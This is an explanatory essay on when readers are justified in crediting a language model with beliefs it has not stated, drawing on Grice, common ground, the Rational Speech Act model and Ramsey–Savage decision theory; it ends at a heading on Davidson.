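# Attributing unstated beliefs to language models from what they say

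## What is it to credit a language model with a belief it has not stated?

People constantly credit one another with beliefs that nobody has stated. If a colleague says that her flight lands in Lyon at nine, she presumably also believes that it lands in France. Belief attribution is saying that a person or system believes something, and an unstated belief is one attributed to a speaker who has not put it into words.

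Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce sentences much like the colleague's, and readers tend to treat them the same way. Suppose a model helping with travel plans writes, "The flight lands in Lyon at nine." The reader concludes that the model believes the flight lands in France. This inference is so easy with the colleague that hardly anyone notices making it, but it is less clear what justifies it with the model.

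Users rely on a model's answers and on what they infer from them. For example, a traveller might skip a visa check because the model seemed to have the country right. Evaluators also rely on attributing beliefs to models, because whether something counts as deception depends on what the deceiver believes (Smolin and Wilder 2026, *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*).

In the Lyon case, a reader attributes a belief to the model. A separate line of research tests whether models can work out what people believe. Psychologists call that ability theory of mind, which *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defines as the capability to recognize, represent and reason about other people's desires, beliefs and intentions. For example, a researcher might tell a model that Anna's flight changed course for Geneva while she slept, then ask where Anna thinks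 she is landing. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) cite studies in which models match human performance on theory-of-mind tasks. A good score reflects how the model handles Anna's beliefs, but leaves open whether the model has any beliefs of its own about the flight. The subject here is the attribution of beliefs to the model.

The *Primer* also collects experiments in which people attributed emotional states, ages and membership of social groups to robots. People will therefore apply theory of mind to machines with little prompting, but this doesn't show that they are right to do so.

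### What a language model is

A language model is an artificial neural network: a large set of simple connected units, with an adjustable numerical weight on each connection. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how probable each possible next token is:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

In Millière and Buckner's example, the model might give the highest probability to "be" after "To be or not to". To generate text, a program picks a probable token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the result. The program produces the sentence about Lyon this way, one token at a time.

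Developers make an assistant in two stages. In pretraining they adjust the weights until the network predicts the next token well across a body of text and code, often trillions of words long. This yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training they train it further on prompts paired with good responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, which pushes its outputs towards being helpful, honest and harmless.

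The prompt is the text that someone gives the model to respond to. The context window is the text that the model can take into account at one time, including the conversation so far. Users often see only part of this text. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) describes a simple question-answering system that puts a hidden prefix before the user's question. The prefix introduces the exchange as a conversation between a human and a knowledgeable AI agent, and includes a few sample questions and answers.

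All this makes "the model" ambiguous. It can mean the base model, an instance (the model together with the text in one context window), or a persona (a character the model plays in its outputs, such as the helpful assistant). The ambiguity matters even in the Lyon example. Training may have stored Lyon's location in the weights, which every conversation shares, but this traveller's nine o'clock flight appears only in the context window that contains the booking. So if anything believes that the flight lands in France, the instance seems a better candidate than the base model.

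Some readers will object that a system that predicts tokens cannot believe anything. Shanahan came close to this view. In his example, a model tells Alice that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda. In his view, Alice may casually remark that the model "knew" this, but the underlying model has only captured which words are likely to follow which, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. He thought that fine-tuning did not change the point. Millière and Buckner describe a similar argument as the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that a model only predicts tokens because developers pretrained it to do so. The objective that shaped a system is not a full description of the system, and the inference also leaves out post-training. They seem right about the inference. This does not establish that models have beliefs, only that settling the question requires studying the trained model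 rather than describing its training objective.

### What a belief is, and what it is to hold one implicitly

Philosophers use "belief" to mean roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). This covers far more than creeds and opinions. Most beliefs are mundane, such as that one has a head or that there is a mug on the desk, and people are thinking about only a few of them at any moment.

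Many philosophers identify beliefs by their typical causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that the shirt is red. Believing that an action would bring about something one wants typically causes an intention to do it. Two further connections bear directly on Lyon. Believing something typically leads to asserting it in conditions that favour sincerity, and someone who reflects on their beliefs will typically come to believe what straightforwardly follows from them. All these connections have exceptions, because people also keep quiet, lie and miss the obvious.

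Philosophers disagree about what must be happening inside something for it to have beliefs. Representationalists require an internal state that represents the world as being a certain way and plays the right part in reasoning and action. Others look to the pattern of behaviour. Interpretationists, for example, hold that a system has the beliefs assigned to it by the interpretation that best makes rational sense of its behaviour. The encyclopedia illustrates the appeal of the behavioural view with Rudolfo, an alien of unknown construction who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points, even if nobody knows what is in his head.

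Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. The mind is unlikely to store each of these beliefs separately. The usual answer is that the person believes explicitly that there are eight planets and believes the rest only implicitly. An implicit belief is an unstated belief that the believer does not store separately but that follows readily from other beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that a belief may count as implicit if its content can be quickly derived from something the person believes explicitly.

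"Swiftly" is a matter of degree, so the boundary is soft. Fewer than nine planets is clearly in. The four-hundredth step of a proof is clearly out, even if every step before it is trivial. There is no exact point at which a consequence stops being something a person believes and becomes something they could work out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a slightly different mark of such beliefs: the person would have assented had anyone put the idea to them. Its example is the belief that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. (Social psychologists use "implicit belief" for something else, usually a racist or sexist attitude that conflicts with what a person consciously endorses. That sense plays no part here.)

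A belief can be unstated without being implicit. A Muscovite in 1937 who thought Stalin's purges were wrong, and kept quiet about it, held that belief explicitly. The Lyon inference involves both explicit and implicit beliefs. Most adults have learned and stored the fact that Lyon is in France, and the speaker had no reason to mention it. But the speaker has probably never thought about this particular flight landing in France, so if they believe that it does, they believe it implicitly.

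### The three premises behind the Lyon inference

Written out, the reader's reasoning needs three premises.

1. Sincerity: the sentence expresses a belief, namely that the flight lands in Lyon at nine.
2. Shared knowledge: the speaker knows that Lyon is in France.
3. Coherence: the speaker holds what follows from the two.

The reader also has to assume coherence, which is easy to overlook because the geographical facts seem to be enough. If the flight lands in Lyon, and Lyon is in France, then the flight lands in France, but the reader wants to know what the speaker believes. With B(p) for "the speaker believes that p", the reader has B(the flight lands in Lyon) and B(Lyon is in France), and wants to conclude B(the flight lands in France). This doesn't follow by logic alone, because a person can believe two things and fail to put them together. The principle that whoever believes some claims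 also believes everything that follows from them is called closure. In its general form it is false of every human being, since anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would then believe all the theorems. The reader needs closure only for a single short step.

Each premise can fail while the other two hold.

If the user had asked for the opening line of a thriller, the flight would be invented and the sentence would express no belief about it, even if the model placed Lyon in the right country and was good at drawing consequences. A reader could not tell this from the sentence alone. Shanahan points out that a model completes "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with Neil Armstrong, and completes a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with the Shire. It produces both in the same way, although only the first corresponds to a fact about the world.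 A model may also produce fiction without being asked to, since *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) defends the more radical view that a model's outputs are never sincere, because they assert nothing.

Suppose that the model took the airport from a real booking and that its sentence does express a belief, but that it thinks Lyon is in Switzerland. A reader who credits it with believing that the flight lands in France is then wrong, because the model's beliefs are coherent and it believes that the flight lands in Switzerland. Such a mistake is far-fetched for a city as well known as Lyon, but not for a village airstrip. With people, one can often infer easy knowledge from hard knowledge. Nobody expects a professional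 mathematician to stumble over whether a kilogram of metal outweighs a kilogram of feathers. Millière and Buckner note that models able to solve advanced mathematics can still fail on variations of this question. The research they cite dates from 2023 and may not describe the newest systems, but it suggests that fluency on hard questions is weaker evidence of ordinary knowledge in a model than in a person.

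Or suppose the model gets the booking right and answers "France" whenever anyone asks where Lyon is, but three lines further down the itinerary advises the traveller to get Swiss francs for the taxi. This advice doesn't cohere with its answer, but people are inconsistent in this way too. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts two accounts of how people store beliefs. In one, all of a person's beliefs form a single connected web, so a change anywhere can affect the whole. In the other, beliefs sit in separate fragments, and updating one need not change another, even when the two are logically related. If fragmentation is common in people, the taxi advice is a reason to be careful about which beliefs to attribute to the model, but not by itself a reason to deny that it has any.

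These failures can look identical to a reader. Advice about Swiss francs might come from a story the model is telling, from a mistake about where Lyon is, or from two correct beliefs that the model never combined. Asking it separately which country Lyon is in would help to tell ignorance from incoherence. A correct answer is also ambiguous. If the reader asks which currency to bring and the model answers "euros", it may have worked out the country only at that moment. Someone who counts whatever a model can quickly derive as a belief can still say that it believed all along that the flight lands in France, while someone who requires a stored representation will say that the question prompted a new belief.

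### Defaults and evidence

A reader of the Lyon sentence normally hasn't checked any of this. The three premises are default assumptions, which people make without specific evidence and drop when they find evidence against them. Coherence is part of what we can call the rationality assumption, which is that a believer's beliefs mostly fit together and that it speaks and acts as they give it reason to. Sincerity also relies on this assumption. The shared-knowledge assumption is that a speaker knows what members of the community generally know.

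Defaults of this kind are common in communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* cites an observation by John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, that people given a puzzle about crossing a river by canoe assume there is no bridge, although the puzzle never rules one out. The philosopher Kent Bach spoke of "jumping to conclusions". On his view, as the same encyclopedia's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* explains it, the hearer does not deliberate, and draws the conclusion unless something in the context makes it implausible.

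Holding a claim by default differs from having evidence for it. The classic treatment is Richard Whately's, in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1846), which *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation* (Godden and Walton 2007) takes as its starting point. For Whately, a presumption in favour of a claim means that the claim stands until someone brings a sufficient reason against it, so the burden of proof lies with whoever disputes it. He insisted that this is not "a preponderance of probability in its favour". A reader who presumes that the model knows where Lyon is has learned nothing about the model, just as a court that presumes a defendant innocent has learned nothing about the defendant. If the reader asks the model where Lyon is and it answers "France", that is evidence, and the premise no longer rests on presumption alone.

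Defaults still rest on reasons. Godden and Walton argue that a presumption can have epistemic, moral or procedural grounds, and that what it takes to overturn it depends on which grounds it has. The presumption of innocence has moral grounds at least in part, and would still hold if most defendants turned out to be guilty. The shared-knowledge assumption seems to rest on experience instead. People assume that an adult stranger knows where Lyon is because, in their experience, most adults do, and the assumption would lose its grounds if that stopped being true. Extending it to language models is therefore justified only if models resemble people in the respects that made the assumption a good one, which cannot be established from experience with people.

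The logician Alfred Sidgwick criticized Whately in 1884, arguing that outside special institutions such as courts, no one has the authority to decide which presumptions are fair. Among human speakers, long practice may settle this instead. For language models there is no such authority and little practice, so a reader who says "of course it knows that" cannot simply put the burden of proof on anyone who doubts it.

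A default can also be defeated in more than one way. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of the conclusion, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt that the premises support the conclusion in the case at hand. Suppose a reader has credited the model with the belief that the flight lands in France. If the model goes on to write that the passengers will land on Swiss soil, that rebuts the attribution. If the reader learns that the sentence opens a thriller, that undercuts it. In the second case, the reader should stop crediting the model with the belief, but has no reason to credit it with the belief that the flight lands somewhere else.

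## How do listeners work out what a speaker believes but leaves unsaid?

The speaker in the Lyon example leaves out a fact because it doesn't need mentioning. Speakers also leave things out because they expect the listener to fill them in. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of how listeners do this. Grice separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implicates, or conveys without saying. In one of his examples, a driver tells a passer-by, "I am out of petrol," and the passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by hasn't said that the garage is open, but mentioning it would be pointless if he knew it was shut. The driver therefore concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open, or at least that it may be.

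Grice thought that listeners can reason this way because conversation is normally a cooperative effort. Participants expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle, and filled it out with four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the conversation requires, and perhaps no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
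- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

An implicature is something the listener must suppose the speaker thinks in order to keep assuming that the speaker is cooperating, so working one out means attributing an unstated belief. But many unstated beliefs are not implicatures, because a speaker implicates something only if she also expects the listener to be able to work it out. The colleague whose flight lands in Lyon believes that Lyon is in France, but she isn't trying to tell anyone so. If a friend had asked whether to bring euros and she had answered, "The flight lands in Lyon," she would have implicated that people pay in euros there.

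### From "some" to "not all"

Suppose a factory manager asks Lena, a chemist, how the tests went, and she replies, "Some of the samples were contaminated." The manager will normally conclude that not all of them were. This doesn't follow logically, since "some" is still true if every sample was contaminated. But it follows in six steps from the maxims in Grice's *Logic and Conversation*, though Grice did not work through this case there. As before, B(p) means that the speaker believes that p.

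1. Lena said that some of the samples were contaminated.
2. She could have said "all" instead, which is just as short and would have told the manager more about something he wants to know.
3. If she had believed that all of them were contaminated, Quantity would have required her to say so, and there is no sign that she is being uncooperative.
4. So she does not believe that all were contaminated: not B(all).
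5. She is well informed about the tests, so she has a view on whether all were contaminated: B(all) or B(not all).
6. So she believes that not all were contaminated: B(not all).

The fifth step is the competence assumption, in which the manager assumes that Lena knows her own results. It differs from the shared-knowledge assumption because most people don't know those results. Without the competence assumption, he can only reach the much weaker conclusion of step 4. For example, Lena may have tested only half the samples so far and found every one of those contaminated. She then doesn't believe that all the samples were contaminated, but she doesn't believe that any were clean either.

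When a speaker says less than the listener needs, whether the listener takes the omission to mean "I don't know" or "no" depends on how well informed they think the speaker is. In one of Grice's examples, A is planning a holiday and wants to visit a friend, so A asks B where the friend lives. B answers, "Somewhere in the South of France." The natural explanation is that B doesn't know which town it is. In another example, a teacher writes a reference for a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job, and mentions only his excellent English and regular attendance. The teacher must know how good his pupil is, so the reader concludes that he thinks the pupil is no good at philosophy.

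The inference from "some" to "not all" is also easy to defeat. Lena can cancel it by adding "and possibly all of them". If the manager had asked only whether he must stop the production line, "some" would have been a complete answer, and step 3 would fail. It would also fail if the company's lawyers had told Lena not to give details. Each of these removes the support for the inference's conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false.

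All of this assumes that people generally follow the maxims, and Grice asked what justifies that. His "dull" answer was that people just do behave this way, having learned to as children. He wanted a better one: that anyone who cares about giving and receiving information has reason to take part in conversations that follow the maxims, because other conversations would not be worth having. He admitted that he was unsure whether he could establish this. The two answers would justify trusting a new kind of speaker in different ways. The first requires experience of how that kind of speaker behaves, and the second requires that it has the aims that make cooperation rational. (Defenders of the principle of charity make a larger claim, that interpreting anyone at all requires assuming that they are mostly rational.)

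### Presupposition and common ground

When someone says, "Ana has stopped smoking," they assert that Ana doesn't smoke now and take for granted that she used to. Her past smoking is a presupposition. One sign of this is that it survives when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "Ana hasn't stopped smoking" and "Has Ana stopped smoking?" both suggest that she used to smoke, although neither asserts that she has stopped.

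The philosopher Robert Stalnaker explained presupposition in terms of what speakers take for granted together. *Common Ground* credits him with introducing the technical notion of common ground in 1978, and describes it as in effect the sum of two people's mutual knowledge, beliefs and suppositions. Speakers presuppose something when they treat it as already part of the common ground, and assert something when they propose adding it. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), the speaker chooses her words to suit the common ground so far, the listener uses it to interpret them, and what they agree he has understood becomes part of it.

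A listener who hears "Ana has stopped smoking" often had no idea that she ever smoked, but he rarely objects. He usually accepts that she did and carries on. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation: if a remark needs a presupposition to be acceptable, then within limits, making the remark creates the presupposition. But if the speaker says, "Ana has stopped robbing banks," most listeners will want to discuss the robberies before carrying on.

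When a listener accommodates "Ana has stopped smoking", they may conclude both that the speaker believes Ana used to smoke and that she did. Only the conclusion about Ana herself depends on whether the speaker is well informed about her. People don't normally take something for granted without having a view on it, so the listener can usually infer the belief even from a badly informed speaker, provided the speaker is sincere. Common ground includes suppositions as well as beliefs, so two readers discussing a detective novel can agree that the detective has stopped smoking without believing that he ever existed.

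### How people know what they share

Two people can both know something without its being common ground. Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981) shows this with an example. Ann and Bob read in the morning paper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races* that night. A later edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Bob sees the correction and circles it. Ann later sees both the correction and his circle, but Bob has no way of knowing that she has. If Ann then asks him whether he has ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight, he will probably think she means *A Day at the Races*, even though they both know it is *Monkey Business* and Ann knows that Bob knows.

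To avoid this, Ann also needs to know that Bob knows that she knows. Clark and Marshall construct further stories in which this isn't enough either, and the series has no end. Ann could never finish checking every level, but people use phrases such as "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight" all the time and take a few seconds at most to do so.

Their solution, which they adapt from Lewis, is that people look for one piece of evidence that supports the whole series. Ann and Bob mutually know that p if some state of affairs G meets three conditions:

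1. Ann and Bob both have reason to believe that G holds.
2. G indicates to both of them that each has reason to believe that G holds.
3. G indicates to both of them that p.

If Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it, the scene is G. Ann can work out any level of this knowledge (for example, that Bob knows that she knows that he knows there is a candle), so she doesn't need to work out any of them.

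The candle example is a case of physical co-presence. Ann has to assume only that Bob is paying attention at the same time as she is, and that he is rational. She can also rely on earlier conversation. Once she has said, "I bought a candle yesterday," she can refer to "the candle", provided that Bob also understood her and remembers what she said.

Listeners can infer what even a stranger knows from a community they share. Ann can assume Bob knows who George Washington was if they mutually know that they are both educated Americans, and if every educated American knows who he was. Clark and Marshall point out that Ann can be more or less confident of both assumptions. She may be sure that Bob is American but less sure that he is a psychiatrist, and she can be more confident that he has heard of Washington than that he knows where Colorado is relative to South Dakota. The knowledge also has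 to be something that members of the shared community would have. Sharing Scottish ancestry with someone gives Ann no reason to expect them to know Freud's theory of neurosis.

Most remarks draw on several sources at once. If Ann says she bought a candle but the wick had broken off, Bob knows about the candle from her words, and about the wick because everyone knows that candles have wicks. In the Lyon example, the city's location is also community knowledge, while a traveller who has discussed the booking with the speaker knows the arrival time from that conversation.

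Lee and Wilks argue in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts* that endless levels of belief about belief are unrealistic. They report that Lee studied records of real dialogues and found no exchange that needed more than two levels. When people misjudged what they shared, they quickly corrected or repeated themselves. These findings are evidence against the view that speakers compute every level, but less so against Clark and Marshall, who argued that speakers with good evidence don't have to.

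### Starting from one's own knowledge

Nobody has surveyed communities such as educated Americans to find out what their members all know, so Ann needs another way to decide what to expect Bob to know. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson reviewed the evidence in 1999 and concluded that people start from what they know themselves. In his account, they first correct for whatever they recognise as unusual in their own knowledge to form a picture of what people in general know, then adjust that picture to a particular person as they learn more about them. *The Projective Way of Knowing* presents the same thesis, that this heuristic is generally useful but people often apply it uncritically and credit others with knowledge those others lack.

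It is reasonable for people to estimate what others know from what they know themselves. Each person is a sample of one from their community, so their knowing something is some evidence that others in it do too. But a person with special training is a poor sample, and people correct for this less than they should. Tullis and Feder (2022), in *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, ran four experiments in which people studied trivia questions and estimated what percentage of novices would know the answers. They say that people's own knowledge consistently contaminates such estimates. They also cite studies in which teachers systematically overestimated what their students knew, across many ages and subjects.

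Computer scientists have turned the heuristic into an explicit rule. ViewGen, a program that Ballim and Wilks developed, models the beliefs of the participants in a dialogue and keeps them in separate sets called environments (Wilks and Hartley, *Belief Ascription and Model Generative Reasoning*). Its default rule, as Lee and Wilks state it, is to ascribe the system's own beliefs to any other agent as required, "unless there is contrary evidence". For example, if the system believes that the world is round, it ascribes this belief to John too, but only when the dialogue makes John's view of the matter relevant. This way, it doesn't have to fill his environment with everything he might believe.

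The contrary evidence is normally an explicit belief that the other agent believes the opposite. If John's environment already contains the belief that the world is flat, the program does not add that it is round. But a small child who has never thought about the shape of the world has no opposing belief to block the rule, so the program would wrongly ascribe to the child the belief that the world is round. Nickerson found that people make the same mistake of overlooking ignorance. Lee and Wilks reduce the problem by applying the rule only to common beliefs, though someone still has to decide which beliefs are common. They handle specialist knowledge with stereotypes, such as a set of medical beliefs that the program ascribes to anyone it classifies as a doctor.

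The rule does not cover goals. If the system wants to sell a car, it can't conclude that John wants to sell one too. Lee and Wilks give two reasons. Goals change faster than beliefs because agents drop them once they have achieved them, and goals often depend on the kind of agent, such as a doctor who aims to cure patients. A deeper reason seems to be that beliefs are supposed to match the world, so people who live in the same world and have similar evidence will tend to agree, but nothing similar makes their goals agree. ViewGen therefore infers an agent's goals from stereotypes and from the agent's actions, by looking for a plan that would explain those actions.

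Lee and Wilks also use the type of remark as evidence of what a speaker believes. In their system, someone who informs a listener of something believes it and wants the listener to believe it, so a listener who assumes the speaker is cooperative can attribute both attitudes to the speaker. Someone who corrects a listener also believes that the listener thinks the opposite. If a travel agent says, "No, Lyon is in France," the customer learns where Lyon is and that the agent thought the customer believed it was somewhere else.

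### The Rational Speech Act model

The argument about Lena's samples treats each step as simply holding or failing. The Rational Speech Act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, replaces the steps with probabilities. It describes a listener who reasons about a speaker, who in turn reasons about a simpler listener:

Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) · P(w)

Speaker: S₁(u | w) ∝ exp(α · [ln L₀(w | u) − C(u)])

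Pragmatic listener: L₁(w | u) ∝ S₁(u | w) · P(w)

In this notation, w is a possible state of the world and u is an utterance. P(w) is how likely the listener thought w was before hearing u, and ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is true in w and 0 if it is false. C(u) is the effort of producing u, measured for example by its length, and α measures how strongly the speaker prefers more useful utterances. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values have to be scaled to add up to 1.

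Suppose the manager knows that at least one sample was contaminated, and thinks it equally likely that all were and that only some were. Lena can say "some" or "all". Both words have a cost of 0, and α is 1.

- A literal listener who hears "some" gives each possibility 1/2, and one who hears "all" is certain that all were contaminated.
- If Lena knows that all were contaminated, "all" has a weight of 1 and "some" has a weight of 1/2, so she says "some" with probability (1/2) / (1 + 1/2) = 1/3. If she knows that only some were, "all" would be false, so she says "some" with probability 1.
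- A pragmatic listener who hears "some" gives "not all" a probability of (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 3/4.

Lena's remark raises the manager's probability for "not all" from 1/2 to 3/4. With α at 4, which makes her much more likely to choose the more informative word, the probability rises to 17/18. The result also depends on the manager's prior expectations. If he had started out 90% sure that every sample was contaminated, then with α at 1 her remark would raise the probability of "not all" only from 10% to 19%.

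This version includes the competence assumption, because the speaker always knows which state the world is in. Letting w stand for what Lena knows removes that assumption. Suppose there are three equally likely cases: she knows that only some samples were contaminated, she knows that all were, or she knows that some were but not whether all were. She says "some" with probability 1/4 if she knows that all were, and always says it in the other two cases. After hearing "some", the manager gives the three cases probabilities of 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. He can be fairly confident (8/9) that Lena does not believe that all were contaminated, which is step 4 of the earlier argument. But the probability that she believes that not all were, which is step 6, is only 4/9, because the manager needs the competence assumption to get from step 4 to step 6.

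*Are explicit belief representations necessary?* (Pan and Bergen, 2025) compares a model of this family with language models on inferences about what speakers believe. In a typical item, the reader is told that Julian is German and that Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" The reader then rates from 0 to 1 how certain Paul is that Julian dances salsa. Paul seems to take this for granted when he asks whether John "knows" it, and much less so when he asks whether John "thinks" it. Background facts also matter. In half the items Julian is Cuban, which makes it more likely that he dances salsa. Pan and Bergen tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 20 such claims with 20 verbs, and used human ratings from an earlier experiment by Degen and Tonhauser.

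All three language models rated the speaker as more certain when the background fact made the content likely, though the effect was small for GPT-4. The comparison with the Rational Speech Act model covered only "know" and "think". On a standard measure of fit, where lower is better, that model scored 222, against 309 for GPT-4, 342 for GPT-4o and 380 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Its predictions also improved on those of every language model, while none of theirs improved on its predictions. The Rational Speech Act model's advantage was less clear when each verb was considered separately. GPT-4's ratings for "know" were very close to the human ones. For "think", the language models' ratings were too low and the Rational Speech Act model's were too high, although it followed the effect of the background facts well.

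Pan and Bergen conclude that inferring others' beliefs as people do might require explicit representations of belief. Their evidence for this is fairly weak. Their version of the Rational Speech Act model had free parameters estimated from human ratings of the same kind of inference, while the language models had only a prompt. The language models are also several generations old. And a language model that predicts people's ratings badly might still represent beliefs internally and use them differently. The study also tests language models as listeners inferring Paul's beliefs, so it leaves open whether such inferences about the models' own beliefs are justified.

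### What these accounts require of a speaker

When the manager reasons about why Lena chose "some", he assumes that she was trying to inform him. Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature includes a similar step: the speaker intends the listener to think the unstated thing, or is at least willing to let him. But words can carry information without any such aim. If a laboratory machine prints "ALL" when every sample fails and "SOME" when only part of the batch does, the manager can infer "not all" from what he knows about the machine, without using the maxims. A reader who doubts that a language model has communicative aims could still learn from its choice of words in this way, given enough evidence of how its words vary with the facts.

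Speakers also fit their words to what they and their listeners share, which Clark and Murphy (1982) call "audience design" in *Audience design in meaning and reference*. If Lena tells the manager that "the usual batch" failed, he can infer that she thinks he knows which batch that is. He can infer much less if she would have said the same thing to a new employee or a journalist.

The speaker has to belong to the community whose knowledge the listener assumes. In Clark and Marshall's account, the listener judges this from signs such as the speaker's accent, surname or way of talking about the revolutions of 1848, and the speaker may offer these signs on purpose so that the listener will use them. The signs work because people who have them usually have the community's knowledge too. But if a tourist memorises one sentence from a phrasebook and asks the way to the station in a flawless accent,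 a local may answer at full speed and give directions from the old post office, wrongly assuming that the tourist speaks the language and knows the town.

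## Why do many philosophers hold that attributing beliefs requires assuming rationality?

Grice's listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating. The argument for the larger claim, that interpreting anyone at all requires assuming that they are largely rational, runs roughly as follows:

1. What people do depends on their beliefs and desires together, and what they say also depends on what they mean by their words.
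2. Any piece of behaviour therefore fits many combinations of beliefs, desires and meanings.
3. So an interpreter who wants to attribute particular beliefs needs some constraint for choosing among the combinations.
4. The only constraint that will do is that people's beliefs should make sense given their evidence, and their behaviour should make sense given their beliefs and desires.
5. So attributing beliefs to people requires assuming that they are largely rational.

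Philosophers disagree mostly about whether rationality is the only constraint that could work. It is easier to see why an interpreter needs some constraint, as a single bet can show.

### One bet, two explanations

Nadia has €4. She can spend it on a ticket that pays €10 if it rains in Lyon tomorrow, and she does. Let P(rain) be her degree of belief that it will rain, from 0 to 1, and let u be how much she values ending up with a given sum. If she chooses the option with the higher expected value, her purchase shows that

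P(rain) · u(€10) + (1 − P(rain)) · u(€0) ≥ u(€4)

Perhaps she thinks rain is likely, with P(rain) = 0.6, and values every euro equally. The ticket is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 euros to her, more than the 4 she gives up.

Or perhaps she thinks rain is unlikely, with P(rain) = 0.2, but she needs €10 for the last bus home. If she values €10 at 100 and any smaller sum at its face value, the ticket is worth 0.2 × 100 = 20 to her, which is again more than 4.

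Both explanations fit the purchase, but she expects rain in only one of them. Her understanding of the words matters too. If the ticket is in French and she thinks *pluie* means sunshine, she may have bought it because she expects a dry day. According to *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, philosophers often refer to the difficulty of separating what someone believes from what they want as the problem of the simultaneous determination of belief and desire.

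### How choices can reveal beliefs

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed a solution in *Truth and Probability*, which he wrote in 1926. It uses further choices, starting with a proposition that is ethically neutral, meaning that the person doesn't care in itself whether it is true. The result of a coin toss will usually do. Suppose Nadia would rather have €10 than nothing, but is indifferent between a ticket that pays €10 on heads and one that pays €10 on tails. Then

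P(heads) · u(€10) + (1 − P(heads)) · u(€0) = P(heads) · u(€0) + (1 − P(heads)) · u(€10)

which rearranges to

(2 · P(heads) − 1) · (u(€10) − u(€0)) = 0

Since she values €10 more than nothing, her probability for heads must be 1/2. This holds however much she wants the money, so we can infer her belief without assuming anything else about her desires.

An observer can then use the coin to measure her desires. If every euro is worth the same to her, she will choose a certain €9 over the heads ticket, which is worth only €5 to her. If she needs €10 for the bus, she will choose the ticket, because €9 won't cover the fare and the ticket might. Enough choices of this kind place everything she might receive on a scale of value whose zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale.

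The scale makes it possible to measure her other beliefs. If she is indifferent between the rain ticket and some certain outcome x, then

P(rain) = (u(x) − u(€0)) / (u(€10) − u(€0))

A cruder test is to offer her a choice between the rain ticket and the heads ticket. The prize is the same, so she will choose the rain ticket if she thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and the heads ticket if she thinks it has a probability of 0.2.

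This method works only if her preferences are consistent. Suppose she prefers the rain ticket to the heads ticket, the heads ticket to one that pays €10 if it stays dry, and the dry ticket to the rain ticket. Her first preference requires P(rain) to be above 1/2 and her last requires it to be below 1/2, so no degree of belief in rain satisfies both. Ramsey therefore stated axioms that preferences must obey. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, describes them as characterising the conditions under which the measurement applies.

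The statistician Leonard Savage proved a more general theorem in 1954. In his framework, an act f produces an outcome f(s) in each possible state of the world s. If a person's preferences among acts obey his axioms, there is a probability function P over states and a value function u over outcomes such that

f is at least as good as g if and only if E[u(f)] ≥ E[u(g)]

where E is the average over states, weighted by P. The axioms require the person to be able to rank any two acts, and to rank them without going round in circles. Another axiom, the sure-thing principle, covers acts that have the same outcome in some states. If two acts both give Nadia €5 whenever it rains, her preference between them should depend only on what they give her when it stays dry.

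Savage's theorem shows that people with such preferences act as if they were maximising expected value, but not that they calculate anything. Ramsey came to see his own theory in a similar way. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped interpreting these probabilities psychologically and instead treated them as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

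Even perfectly consistent choices don't by themselves determine a person's degrees of belief. Suppose all Nadia's bets fit a 0.6 degree of belief in rain, with a euro worth the same to her in any weather. They fit a 0.5 degree of belief equally well if a euro is worth 1.2 to her on a wet day and 0.8 on a dry one, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Only these products affect which bets she takes. Savage gets a unique probability by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state, which is an assumption about what Nadia wants.

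An interpreter who credits her with strange enough desires can also make sense of the circular preferences. She might strongly want never to hold the kind of ticket she was offered last. In an essay on the psychology of language models, the computer scientist Bryan Wilder argues more generally that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences will rationalize any behaviour, so attributing beliefs is only useful relative to some standard for what an agent ought to believe in its circumstances. Consistency alone doesn't supply that standard.

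### Davidson and the principle of charity

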